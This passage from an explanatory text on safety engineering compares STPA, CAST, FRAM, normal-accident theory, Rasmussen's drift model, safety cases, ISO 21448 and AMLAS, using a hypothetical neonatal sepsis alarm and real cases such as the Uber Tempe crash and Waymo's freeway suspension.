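Leveson and Thomas remark that just drawing the structure can make a flaw obvious. Here, the "None" in the third row shows that the developers can change the threshold but have no way to learn whether they should.

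The analyst identifies missing feedback by taking each controller's responsibility and asking what information the controller needs to carry it out. Suppose the developers are responsible for keeping the share of missed sepsis cases below a limit. They need to know which infants had sepsis but received no alert. A log of alerts does not include these cases, so the developers need the final diagnosis of every infant, with or without an alert.

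The fourth row depends on whether physicians must act on the alarm. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of the structure because a program that gives a doctor information does not obviously control the doctor. If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, they are at the top and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system moves above them and the alarm becomes a command. The table uses the second version and assumes a ward rule that a clinician must assess every infant for whom the system raises an alert.

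According to Leveson and Thomas, choosing wrongly here would probably make little difference. An analyst who recorded the alert as feedback would not examine it in step 3, but step 4 covers missing and late feedback and should uncover the same problems.

### STPA step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each command and looks for contexts where it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not be given, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The fourth applies only to commands that last over time. The table for "raise alert" is based on the assumption that an alert stays on the screen until the system clears it.

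| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The system does not raise an alert when an infant has sepsis and no clinician suspects it | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The system raises an alert when the infant has no infection | H-2 |
| Given | UCA-3: The system raises an alert under another infant's name when an infant has sepsis | H-1, H-2 |
| Wrong time | UCA-4: The system raises an alert more than TBD hours after sepsis begins | H-1 |
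| Wrong time | UCA-5: The system raises an alert when an infant has sepsis but a blood culture cannot yet detect it | H-1 |
| Wrong order | UCA-6: The system raises an alert for a stable infant before one for an infant who is deteriorating, when only one clinician is on duty | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-7: The system clears the alert before a clinician has seen it, when the infant has sepsis | H-1 |
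| Continued too long | UCA-8: The system keeps showing the alert after a clinician has ruled out sepsis | H-1, H-2 |

UCA-5 is easy to miss because the system is meant to give early warnings. Rismani and colleagues note that a blood culture tends to show sepsis only once the illness is well advanced. A clinician who orders a blood culture after a very early alert may get a negative result, conclude that the alert was false, and pay less attention to the next one. With UCA-8, staff may get used to a screen that is always lit and overlook a new alert, or a doctor starting a shift may treat an infant based on an old one.

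Each entry names the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the hazard. The context must describe the real situation, not the controller's information about it. An entry such as "The system raises no alert because its readings are out of date" would be a mistake at this stage, because it gives one cause and might keep the analyst from looking for others.

An entry stays in the table even if an existing safeguard might prevent the harm, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. For example, UCA-1 stays even though a nurse may well notice a sick infant whom the model has missed. In a fault tree, the analyst would instead multiply the probability that the model misses the infant by the probability that the nurse does.

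The analyst then reverses each entry to get a constraint on the controller. UCA-7, for example, becomes the requirement that the system keep an alert on the screen until a clinician acknowledges it. The same procedure applies when the controller is a person. Rismani and colleagues found that a physician could fail to order a blood test for an infant, order it needlessly, or order it too early or too late.

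Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. The claim is convincing because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But a complete set of categories does not guarantee that an analyst will think of every context. An analyst who did not know how slowly a blood culture detects sepsis would probably leave out UCA-5.

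### STPA step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may break down, follow a bad control algorithm, receive an unsafe command from another controller or have a false model of the process it controls. The model may be false because feedback is wrong, late or missing, or because the controller misread it. The analyst also looks for cases in which the controller gives the right command but the command is not carried out properly.

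A scenario is complete only when it gives a cause that a designer can address. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example, automatic brakes do not engage on landing because their controller receives no signal that the aircraft has touched down. The analyst must then explain why the signal is missing. On a wet runway, for instance, the wheels may slide over the water without turning fast enough to register.

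Five scenarios for the sepsis system follow, all illustrative.

If an infant has sepsis but the system raises no alert, the clinician may conclude that the infant is free of sepsis, because the screen shows a green tick beside the infant's name and the alerts have been right for months. The absence of an alert is weak evidence of health, given how many cases the model may miss. A clinician may also read an alert as a diagnosis and start antibiotics without ordering a test.

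**The developers never learn about missed cases.** The hospital buys new heart-rate monitors that smooth out brief changes. The model depended on some of those changes, so it now misses more infants. The clinicians eventually diagnose these infants, but nobody sends the diagnoses to the developers, so they leave the threshold unchanged.

**A limit on alerts blocks a necessary alert.** Suppose the hospital adopts the simulation's limit of three alarms a day and enforces it by blocking every later alert until midnight. After three false alarms in the morning, the system sends no alert for an infant who develops sepsis that afternoon, so a safeguard against one hazard has caused another.

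The system raises a correct alert during a shift change. The departing doctor assumes the arriving doctor will answer it, and the arriving doctor assumes the departing doctor already has, so neither answers it. Leveson and Thomas warn that this problem can arise wherever two controllers share a process without a link between them.

**The readings freeze.** A sensor comes loose and the system keeps scoring old readings, as in the FMEA table.

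The analyst turns each scenario into a requirement and passes it to whoever can meet it.

| Scenario | Design requirement | Would a failure table contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence taken as an all-clear | The display must not present the absence of an alert as a sign of low risk. Nurses must assess every infant on schedule, whatever the system shows | Unlikely if the table covers equipment; possible if it covers people's tasks |
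| Developers unaware of missed cases | The hospital must send the developers every infant's final diagnosis each month. A named person must suspend the alerts if the share of missed cases exceeds TBD | Very unlikely, because no existing part has failed |
| Limit blocks an alert | The system must not block the first alert for any infant. The developers must reduce false alarms in some other way | Unlikely, because the limit works as specified |
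| Alert left to someone else | The ward must name one clinician for each infant at all times. The system must alert a second person if nobody responds within TBD minutes | Possible if the table covers people's tasks |
| Frozen readings | The display must go blank and notify staff when no new reading arrives for TBD minutes | Likely, because a part has failed |

The second row shows the clearest difference. An FMEA team works through the parts a system has, so its list doesn't include a feedback path that nobody built. The team easily finds the frozen readings because the part that produces them is on the list. The other verdicts depend on who does the analysis. The hospital table by Mercolli and colleagues included a physician misled by the model, so failure tables can cover human misunderstanding. A HAZOP team that applied the word "no" to the flow of diagnoses might also notice the missing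 path. Leveson and Thomas hold that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, though Leveson concedes that most published comparisons have methodological weaknesses.

STPA also produces a lot of material. Rismani and colleagues, whose guidelines adapt the method to AI systems, suggest that an analyst can usually find two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action. The eight entries for "raise alert" would therefore lead to between 16 and 40 scenarios, and "raise alert" is only one of many commands. STPA has no equivalent of the risk priority number for sorting them. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, putting a death ahead of a wasted hour, but most scenarios on a neonatal ward lead to the same loss.

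### CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the matching method for analyzing past accidents. The investigator reconstructs the control structure as it was at the time and examines it from the physical equipment up to management and regulators, establishing what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what feedback it had, and what model of the situation led to its actions.

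CAST has no step for choosing a root cause, the one event or error to which many investigators try to trace an accident. For the Mars Polar Lander, that might be the missing line in the software requirements, and the remedy would be to add it. Leveson instead sorts causes into three levels, and investigators using CAST are supposed to cover all three.

The first level covers the events, here the engines stopping and the craft falling. The second covers the conditions that produced them, such as software that treated a signal from the legs as a landing. The third covers why the organisation let those conditions arise. For the lander, an investigator would ask how the engineers who knew about the false signals were supposed to tell the software team, whose approval was needed to start the program early, and why no test before launch exposed the problem. Adding the missing requirement would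 protect the next lander from false leg signals, while fixing the organisational problems might also protect it from other omissions.

The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) includes findings on how the project was run, reviewed, designed and tested. This makes it almost as broad as a CAST analysis, though it was not one. The board also examined the decision to do without data from the descent. In Leveson's terms, that decision left the engineers on Earth without a feedback path, the same flaw that leaves the sepsis developers unaware of the cases their model misses.

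The approach makes it harder for an investigation to stop at the last person involved. Suppose an infant dies after a clinician ignores an alert. An investigator looking for a root cause might write "clinician did not respond" and recommend more training. With CAST, the investigator would also find out how many false alerts the clinician had received that night, whether the ward's rules assigned anyone to answer alerts, and whether managers knew how often staff dismissed them. Leveson complains that most accident reports label such events as human or software failures and go no further.

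Organisations need to decide what to fix first. A single root cause makes that easy, whereas a CAST investigation may produce dozens of recommendations. Leveson would give priority to the third level, because the same weaknesses in management contribute to many different accidents. Her examples include overconfidence and production pressure, but these are easy to find in almost any organisation after an accident, so a finding is more useful when it names the missing control, such as a rule that someone must approve any change to when a program starts.

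### Does "control" cover too much?

Rismani and colleagues recommend STPA but acknowledge that its diagrams of commands and feedback do not capture shared decisions or social influence well. For example, a nurse and a doctor may decide together that an infant looks unwell, with neither directing the other. A junior doctor may also delay ordering a blood culture because a senior colleague mocked the last one, even though the senior colleague gave no instruction.

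Leveson and Thomas reply that they use "control" broadly. It can come from a design feature, a procedure, a regulation, an insurer, workplace culture or a person's own interests. They also stress that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow from a manager to a nurse means only that the manager has a way to direct the nurse, and part of the analyst's job is to work out when the nurse will not comply. Sometimes disobedience is safer, as when a pilot departs from an air traffic controller's instructions to protect the flight. For people who work as equals, the analyst can draw horizontal arrows to show that they share information but have no authority over each other.

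This answers the criticism that STAMP treats people as machines that follow orders. But if culture and self-interest are forms of control, it is hard to think of an accident that did not involve inadequate control somewhere, so the theory rules out very little as an explanation of why accidents happen. That weakness matters less for STPA, since engineers can judge a method by whether its questions help them find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

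By that standard, the method is still weak on social influence. An analyst who follows the four steps will ask whether the junior doctor could order the test late, and will look for reasons in the doctor's training, procedures and past experience. The analyst could record the senior colleague's mockery under past experience, but nothing in the method prompts the analyst to ask about it, and the people who know about it may not take part in the analysis. Hollnagel, by contrast, begins with how people adjust to one another in everyday work.

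## The view that accidents grow out of normal work

Some researchers trace accidents to the same everyday work that usually goes well. On a busy hospital ward, for example, staff save time, cover for one another and bend rules to suit particular patients, and occasionally these habits combine to cause an accident. These researchers include sociologists, engineers and psychologists, and they disagree about how preventable such accidents are.

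### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them, because of two structural properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Macrae (2022) summarises both in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so a small disturbance can cause trouble somewhere unexpected. Tight coupling means that parts depend heavily on one another, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

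Operators can manage either property alone. They have time to work out what is happening in a complex system if it is loosely coupled, and they can plan their response to a tightly coupled system in advance if it is simple. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, they have to understand something new quickly. Macrae suggests the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and caused a trillion-dollar fall in US share prices that lasted about 36 minutes.

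Perrow's theory helps explain why a safeguard can add risk. A new safety device adds connections to the system, and its designers may not foresee all of them. For example, the daily limit on sepsis alerts can block a necessary warning. Backups can also hide deterioration. If nurses catch most of the cases the model misses, the ward may not notice for months that the model is missing more cases than before.

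The natural remedy is to simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Macrae recommends separating the stages of a process, giving someone the job of approving changes, and adding "circuit breakers" that stop a failure from spreading. Circuit breakers add parts to a system, so the theory does not rule out all safeguards. The theory is hard to apply in advance because Perrow rated industries on complexity and coupling by judgement and had no way to measure either.

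### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, was more interested in how a system changes over time. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes out of business beyond the first, the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves people away from the first boundary, and people look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves them away from the second. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary.

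An accident can develop without any single step being reckless. People try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

Layers of protection make this drift hard to see, because skipping one layer usually has no visible effect. On the neonatal ward, a doctor can safely shorten routine examinations as long as the alarm catches the sick infants, and the developers can safely raise the alarm threshold as long as doctors examine every infant thoroughly. If both happen, the ward loses most of its protection, even though neither the doctor nor the developers have seen anything go wrong.

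Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. The company had moved it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and managers were pressing crews to save time. People in separate departments had made these decisions at different times, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if someone had prevented the final mistake, another would probably have caused an accident later.

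Rasmussen is therefore sceptical of investigations that stop once they find a broken rule. Workers almost never follow instructions exactly, and civil servants who want to strike without walking out "work to rule", which means following every rule exactly. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. With a colleague, Rasmussen developed the AcciMap, a chart that arranges the decisions behind an accident by level, from government policy down to equipment.

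Widening the safety margin may not help for long, because people adapt to it. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, may use the extra grip to drive faster. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but only while they continue. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise recovering near it. A hospital could show doctors where the boundary is by telling them each month how many infants turned out to have sepsis after someone dismissed an alert.

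Rasmussen also described risk management as a control task, as Leveson later did in STAMP. His account is hard to apply because the boundary is hard to find before an accident. Leveson, who draws on his work, says that people can usually find it only by crossing it.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations seem to resist the drift. Researchers began to study them in the 1980s and named them high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are among the best-known cases. The abstract of a World Bank workshop held in October 1989 describes them as having adapted to work efficiently, and still safely, close to the boundary of safe operation. The usual explanation is a culture in which staff at every level look for small signs of trouble, speak up about them, and keep specific possible failures in mind instead of trusting a good record.

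Leveson objects that researchers in this literature confuse reliability with safety, since a hospital does not become safer by performing a dangerous procedure more consistently. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because by Leveson's own account the researchers define these organisations by their low accident rates.

Leveson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a low accident rate does not show that an organisation follows the principles, or that the principles caused the low rate. She credits ordinary safety engineering instead, and says that organisations that followed the principles "religiously" were involved in some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Two disasters are also weak evidence, because a company can adopt the vocabulary without changing how it works. A fair test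 would first rate how well organisations follow the principles and then count their accidents.

### Safety-II and work as imagined

Erik Hollnagel extends the interest in good performance to all work. He uses "Safety-I" for the aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, and "Safety-II" for the aim of having as many things as possible go right. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) bases Safety-II on the "principle of equivalence", which is that things that go well and things that go wrong happen in much the same way.

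He starts from the fact that nobody can specify work completely. Time, staff and information are nearly always short, so people adjust what they do to the conditions they find. The same shortages make these adjustments approximate. They are usually close enough, so most work succeeds, but occasionally they are not. *Introduction to FRAM* contrasts this with two older ways of explaining accidents. Investigators once looked for a fallible person, and from the 1990s they looked for working conditions that made people fail, but in both cases they were still looking for a human error.

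Hollnagel also separates work as imagined, the job as managers and rule-writers picture it, from work as done. The gap can be wide. McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018), in *Participatory design of an improvement intervention*, cite research in which only 10–20% of patients received sepsis care that fully followed the recommendations. They also interviewed nurses on Scotland's health advice phone line, who use an algorithm to decide how urgently a caller needs to be seen. One had stopped referring to it and treated it as "only a guide". This nurse asked callers about confusion and listened to the patient's breathing over the phone.

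A designer who knew only the written algorithm might automate it and leave out the breathing check. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* raises the same problem for machines that help with wound care. Developers often work from textbooks and policies, so the researchers observed 28 treatments in a hospital.

### How FRAM works

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is Hollnagel's method for describing work as done. The analyst first lists the activities the work requires, called functions, and names each with a verb, such as "to assess an infant". The functions can be listed in any order because the list is not a flow chart. The analyst then describes each function using up to six aspects. The illustrative example covers a doctor assessing an infant after a sepsis alert.

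| Aspect | Meaning | Example | Function at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | Alert on the screen | To raise an alert |
| Output | The result | Decision about a blood culture | To order a blood culture |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand, but does not start the function | Clean hands | To wash hands |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | A doctor who is free | To staff the shift |
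| Control | What guides or regulates it | Ward rule on alerts; colleagues' expectations | To write ward rules; to supervise junior doctors |
| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | Within 30 minutes of the alert | To write ward rules |

The last column shows the couplings. Every aspect except the output must be the output of some other function, so a gap in the table means that a function is missing. To keep the model from growing forever, the analyst treats some functions as background, assuming they stay constant during the work. Staffing could be a background function in a study of one quiet night, but not in a study of a whole winter.

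Control includes social expectations as well as written rules, so an analyst who fills in the control row for a junior doctor has a reason to ask what senior colleagues say about needless blood tests. The steps of STPA do not prompt that question. The analyst may still skip this row, because Hollnagel lets analysts leave out aspects that seem irrelevant.

The next step is to describe how each output varies. In the simple version, an output can be too early, on time, too late or absent, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. "Acceptable" means that the person who receives it has to make some adjustment to use it. The variation may come from the function itself (a tired doctor, for example), from its surroundings, or from the functions before it. Hollnagel assumes that people vary often and widely, that organisations vary slowly but widely, and that technology hardly varies unless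 there is reason to think otherwise. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues had to drop the assumption about technology when they applied FRAM to an AI coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

Then the analyst works out which couplings are active in a particular situation and looks for places where variations reinforce or cancel one another. Hollnagel calls the reinforcement functional resonance, by analogy with small, well-timed pushes that make a swing go high. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to monitor the variation and dampen or encourage it.

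McNab and colleagues followed this procedure for suspected sepsis in patients outside hospital. They identified 14 main functions from 15 interviews and a set of admission records, and the output of every function varied. For instance, the urgency that phone staff assigned to patients was not associated with whether those patients were later admitted to hospital with suspected sepsis. Six local clinicians and managers then used the model to check proposed improvements against how staff actually worked. The study ended with a plan for improvements, so it cannot show whether patients benefited.

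### A missed case with nothing broken

The sepsis alarm can contribute to a death without any fault that an inspector would recognise. In this illustrative case, the hospital set the threshold some years ago. The ward now admits more very small infants, whose heart rates vary more, and alerts have risen from three a night to nine. Nobody has adjusted the threshold, because it still catches as large a share of sepsis cases as at the start.

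A full assessment takes 20 minutes, so nine would take three hours of one doctor's night. The doctors have learned to look briefly at the infant and the monitor, and do a full assessment only if something seems wrong. This is nearly always the right decision, and it leaves them more time for infants who are plainly ill.

One night a doctor is covering two rooms for an absent colleague when an alert sounds for an infant with early sepsis. The infant looks well, as infants often do at that stage. The doctor plans to return within the hour, but an emergency in the other room takes four hours, and by then the infant is in danger.

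In FRAM terms, the threshold and the staffing were acceptable, the alert came on time but was hard to tell from false ones, and the assessment was quick and imprecise. None of these variations was large enough to count as a failure, but each made the next one matter more. On another night, a nurse might have mentioned that the infant was feeding poorly, and the doctor would have stayed.

An FMEA team could have written "doctor dismisses alert" in its table, and an STPA analyst could have found several reasons for it. FRAM has the advantage of showing the purpose of the brief look, which is to leave time for other sick infants. If managers respond to the death by requiring a full assessment after every alert, they take three hours a night away from those infants. A better response is to review the threshold whenever the mix of patients changes and to track how long doctors spend on each alert,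 because shorter times can be an early sign that they have stopped trusting the alerts.

FRAM gives analysts little help in choosing among combinations of functions, which is a weakness of the method. Fourteen functions make 91 pairs, not counting larger groups. Hollnagel acknowledges that FRAM is more qualitative than quantitative, because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. An analyst who already knows how an accident happened can pick out the combination that mattered far more easily than an analyst trying to prevent one.

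### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae combined several of these ideas in a study of one accident involving AI. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each change, it could no longer use her earlier movement to predict her path. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an emergency, but a function meant to prevent needless braking delayed any response by one second. The software then sounded an alarm but did not brake hard, because the designers had relied on the human operator to deal with an imminent crash. The operator had been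 looking away from the road, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Macrae analysed 48 public documents on the crash, including federal investigation reports, Uber's own safety reviews and press articles. He sorted his findings into five sources of risk, whose initials form the framework's name, SOTEC.

| Source | What it covers | Example from the crash |
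|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on one another | A wrong classification disrupted the prediction of her path, which delayed the response |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and regulation | Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and had no safety management system |
| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have prevented a fatal collision, was off |
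| Epistemic | What people know and fail to learn | Operators often met pedestrians crossing mid-road, but the software still handled them poorly |
| Cultural | Shared values and habits | Managers reportedly focused on miles driven and a smooth ride, and staff could not halt testing |

Much of the sequence came from deliberate choices, and it fits the older theories well. The one-second delay was a safeguard that added risk, as Perrow would expect. The loss of the second operator and the pressure for a comfortable ride look like the drift Rasmussen described.

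The framework's usefulness beyond this crash is less certain. Macrae calls it provisional because it rests on a single case and some of the press reporting is contested. He suggests that it could also explain failures in medicine, such as a model that rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they had asthma. Those patients had done well in the training data because their hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. Macrae classifies this failure as technological, but the developers' ignorance of hospital practice would fit the epistemic category equally well. Because one failure can fit several categories, the five categories are more useful as prompts for an investigator than as a way to sort causes.

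### Can people learn safety from success?

Leveson rejects Safety-II and calls her own approach Safety-III, meaning safety engineering based on systems theory. She says Hollnagel's Safety-I describes an industry that never existed, because engineers and doctors have always tried to prevent harm before it happens. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments to prevent outbreaks.

She also finds his terms too vague to use. If "going right" means that a chemical plant meets its daily quota and "going wrong" means that it pollutes the area, both can increase together, so more success does not imply less harm. This criticism is sound, and a hospital that wanted to apply Safety-II would first have to say which outcomes it meant.

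Her most serious objection is that past success can mislead people about what is safe. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in their own habits led to a massive overdose. When staff skip a step and nothing happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe. People also cannot adapt to an emergency unless the design gives them timely information and some means to act. Trained operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan tried to respond to the disaster, but they had neither because the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement.

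Hollnagel's guide to FRAM predates these criticisms in Leveson's *Safety-III*, but its principle of equivalence suggests a reply. An investigator who studies only accidents cannot tell which of the actions that preceded them were unusual. On the sepsis ward, the doctor's brief look would seem to be the cause of the death, and only someone who had watched uneventful nights would know that every doctor did the same. Leveson says that investigators already know how things usually go right, but the Scottish interviews suggest that they often know only the prescribed procedure.

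One of Leveson's cases supports both her view and Hollnagel's. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. She had left it out in similar cases without harm, but this operation was of a new type that required it. Nobody had told her this, and everyone involved thought that someone else was giving the drug. She did the same thing whether the outcome was good or bad, which is what Hollnagel means by equivalence. But she had also learned the wrong lesson from her earlier successes, as Leveson would predict. An observer of normal work could have reported that nurses left out the drug, but only someone who had analysed the hazards of the new operation would have known that this was dangerous.

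## The view that safety must be demonstrated

A hospital could know about such a danger and still carry on as before. A team can use FMEA, STPA or FRAM to find out what might go wrong, but these methods do not require the team to convince an outsider that it has dealt with the danger. People who hold the fourth view want to add this step and give the outsider the power to refuse permission.

The idea that safety must be demonstrated began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The offshore oil industry adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Under the older approach, a regulator wrote detailed rules and a company counted as safe if it followed them. Wilkinson, drawing on experience as an offshore regulator, argues in *Wilkinson Review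 of Leveson Paper* that rules alone could never have kept up with changes in technology. Drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production vessels also differ too much for one rulebook. Britain and Australia kept some fixed rules but made each operator responsible for explaining why its installation was safe. AI developers are in a similar position, since there are few settled rules for a model to satisfy.

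### Claims, argument and evidence

The explanation is called a safety case, and it consists of claims, evidence, and an argument, which is the reasoning that connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result.

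The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose a hospital claims that its sepsis alarm warns early enough, and its evidence is that the model flagged 47% of cases in old records before any doctor suspected sepsis. The hospital still has to explain why results from old records should hold for current patients, and why 47% is enough.

Many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the main claim sits at the top and branches into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Boxes at the side record the assumptions and the context, which covers the system, its setting and its use. If the context changes, the argument may no longer hold.

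### A safety case for the sepsis alarm

The top claim of an illustrative safety case might be that the alarm is acceptably safe for very premature infants on this ward when used alongside the staff's usual checks. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests taking the standard from an existing system, published standards or the views of experts and users. The hospital in this example uses the ward's own past as the standard, so late treatment and needless antibiotics must harm no more infants than they did before the alarm was introduced.

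| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model flags enough cases early enough, with few enough false alarms | Tests on recent records from this ward that the developers never saw, with separate results for the smallest infants |
| Staff answer alarms in time and still watch the infants for whom no alarm sounds | A three-month trial on the ward, with response times and a log of scheduled examinations |
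| The hospital will notice if either of these stops being true | Monthly reports of every infant's final diagnosis, and a rehearsal of switching the alarm off |

The argument is that the alarm does not treat infants itself, so it can affect their treatment only through what staff do, or fail to do, because of it. If it is accurate enough and staff respond without neglecting the other infants, the infants should be no worse off. The argument would need a separate branch to cover privacy.

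A three-month trial is too short to show whether staff will come to rely on the alarm, and this doubt could defeat the whole case. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. To answer it, the hospital could measure the hours from first recorded symptoms to treatment for every infant the model missed. If that delay has grown since the hospital introduced the alarm, the second sub-claim is false and the top claim fails too, however accurate the model is.

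### Harm from a system that works as designed

The standards for AI parts add detail about which claims to make and which evidence to collect. Car makers already had ISO 26262, which adapts safety integrity levels to vehicles and covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. But a camera with no fault can still cause a crash if its design cannot handle driving into low sun. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers dangers from systems that work as designed but whose design is insufficient, and dangers from foreseeable misuse. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg is an example of insufficient design, because its designers had not provided for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

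The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The illustrative examples here concern a car that brakes automatically for obstacles.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera and the car does not brake |
| Unknown | A boat has fallen off a trailer. Nobody thought of this, but the car would stop | Someone carries a large mirror across the road, and the model takes the reflection for open road. Nobody thought of this either |

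(The examples in the bottom row cheat a little, since writing them down makes them known.)

Developers want known, harmless scenarios to make up as much of real driving as possible. When they know a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the design or narrow the operating domain, for instance by disabling a self-driving feature when the sun is low. They have to find unknown hazards before they can address them, through road tests, simulations with varied conditions and other companies' accidents. Unknown harmless scenarios need no remedy, though a software update can turn one into a hazard without anyone noticing.

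Nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown, so developers can only argue that further testing now finds new ones too rarely to matter. Someone then has to judge whether the developers searched thoroughly enough.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports that its cars had by then carried employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year. The company had also staged rare events on private tracks, including speeding motorcyclists and cars flipping over, and trained its software on thousands of synthetic scenarios. Waymo had foreseen the problem of roadworks. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director said at the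 launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger said his car sped up among the construction signs, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Its recall report said cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, as Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company made corrections and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

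On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

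In the terms of ISO 21448, freeway closures were a known hazard by June at the latest, and arguably before launch. Neither Waymo's analysis before release nor its later corrections controlled the hazard. The new software may have handled closures like those in the spring but not one laid out differently, in which case unknown hazards remained within a known category. Or the corrections may have made entries into closures rarer, but not rare enough. A claim that "the car handles construction zones" would obscure both possibilities, so a useful safety case would list the kinds of closure and give the evidence for each. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes cannot replace that evidence, because work zones are a small part of all driving.

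The department has put the burden of proof on the company. Before it considers lifting the ban, it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

### AMLAS in six stages

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build a safety case for a single machine-learning component during its development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument with its own claims and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a model that brakes for pedestrians and reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The sepsis examples in the table are illustrative.

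| Stage | What the team does | For the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must help to meet | The component must give early warning of sepsis; nurses remain responsible for scheduled examinations |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into properties of the model that a tester can measure | Flag at least 60% of cases before a doctor suspects them, even with a tenth of the readings missing |
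| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Records from the monitors now in use, with enough of the smallest infants |
| 4. Learning | Trains several candidate models, records the reason for each choice and selects one | A logistic regression, because clinicians can see what each measurement contributes |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers try to break the model | Records from another hospital, with simulated loose sensors |
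| 6. Deployment | Connects the model to the real system, tests it there and monitors it | Silent running beside the usual care, then live alarms with regular checks |

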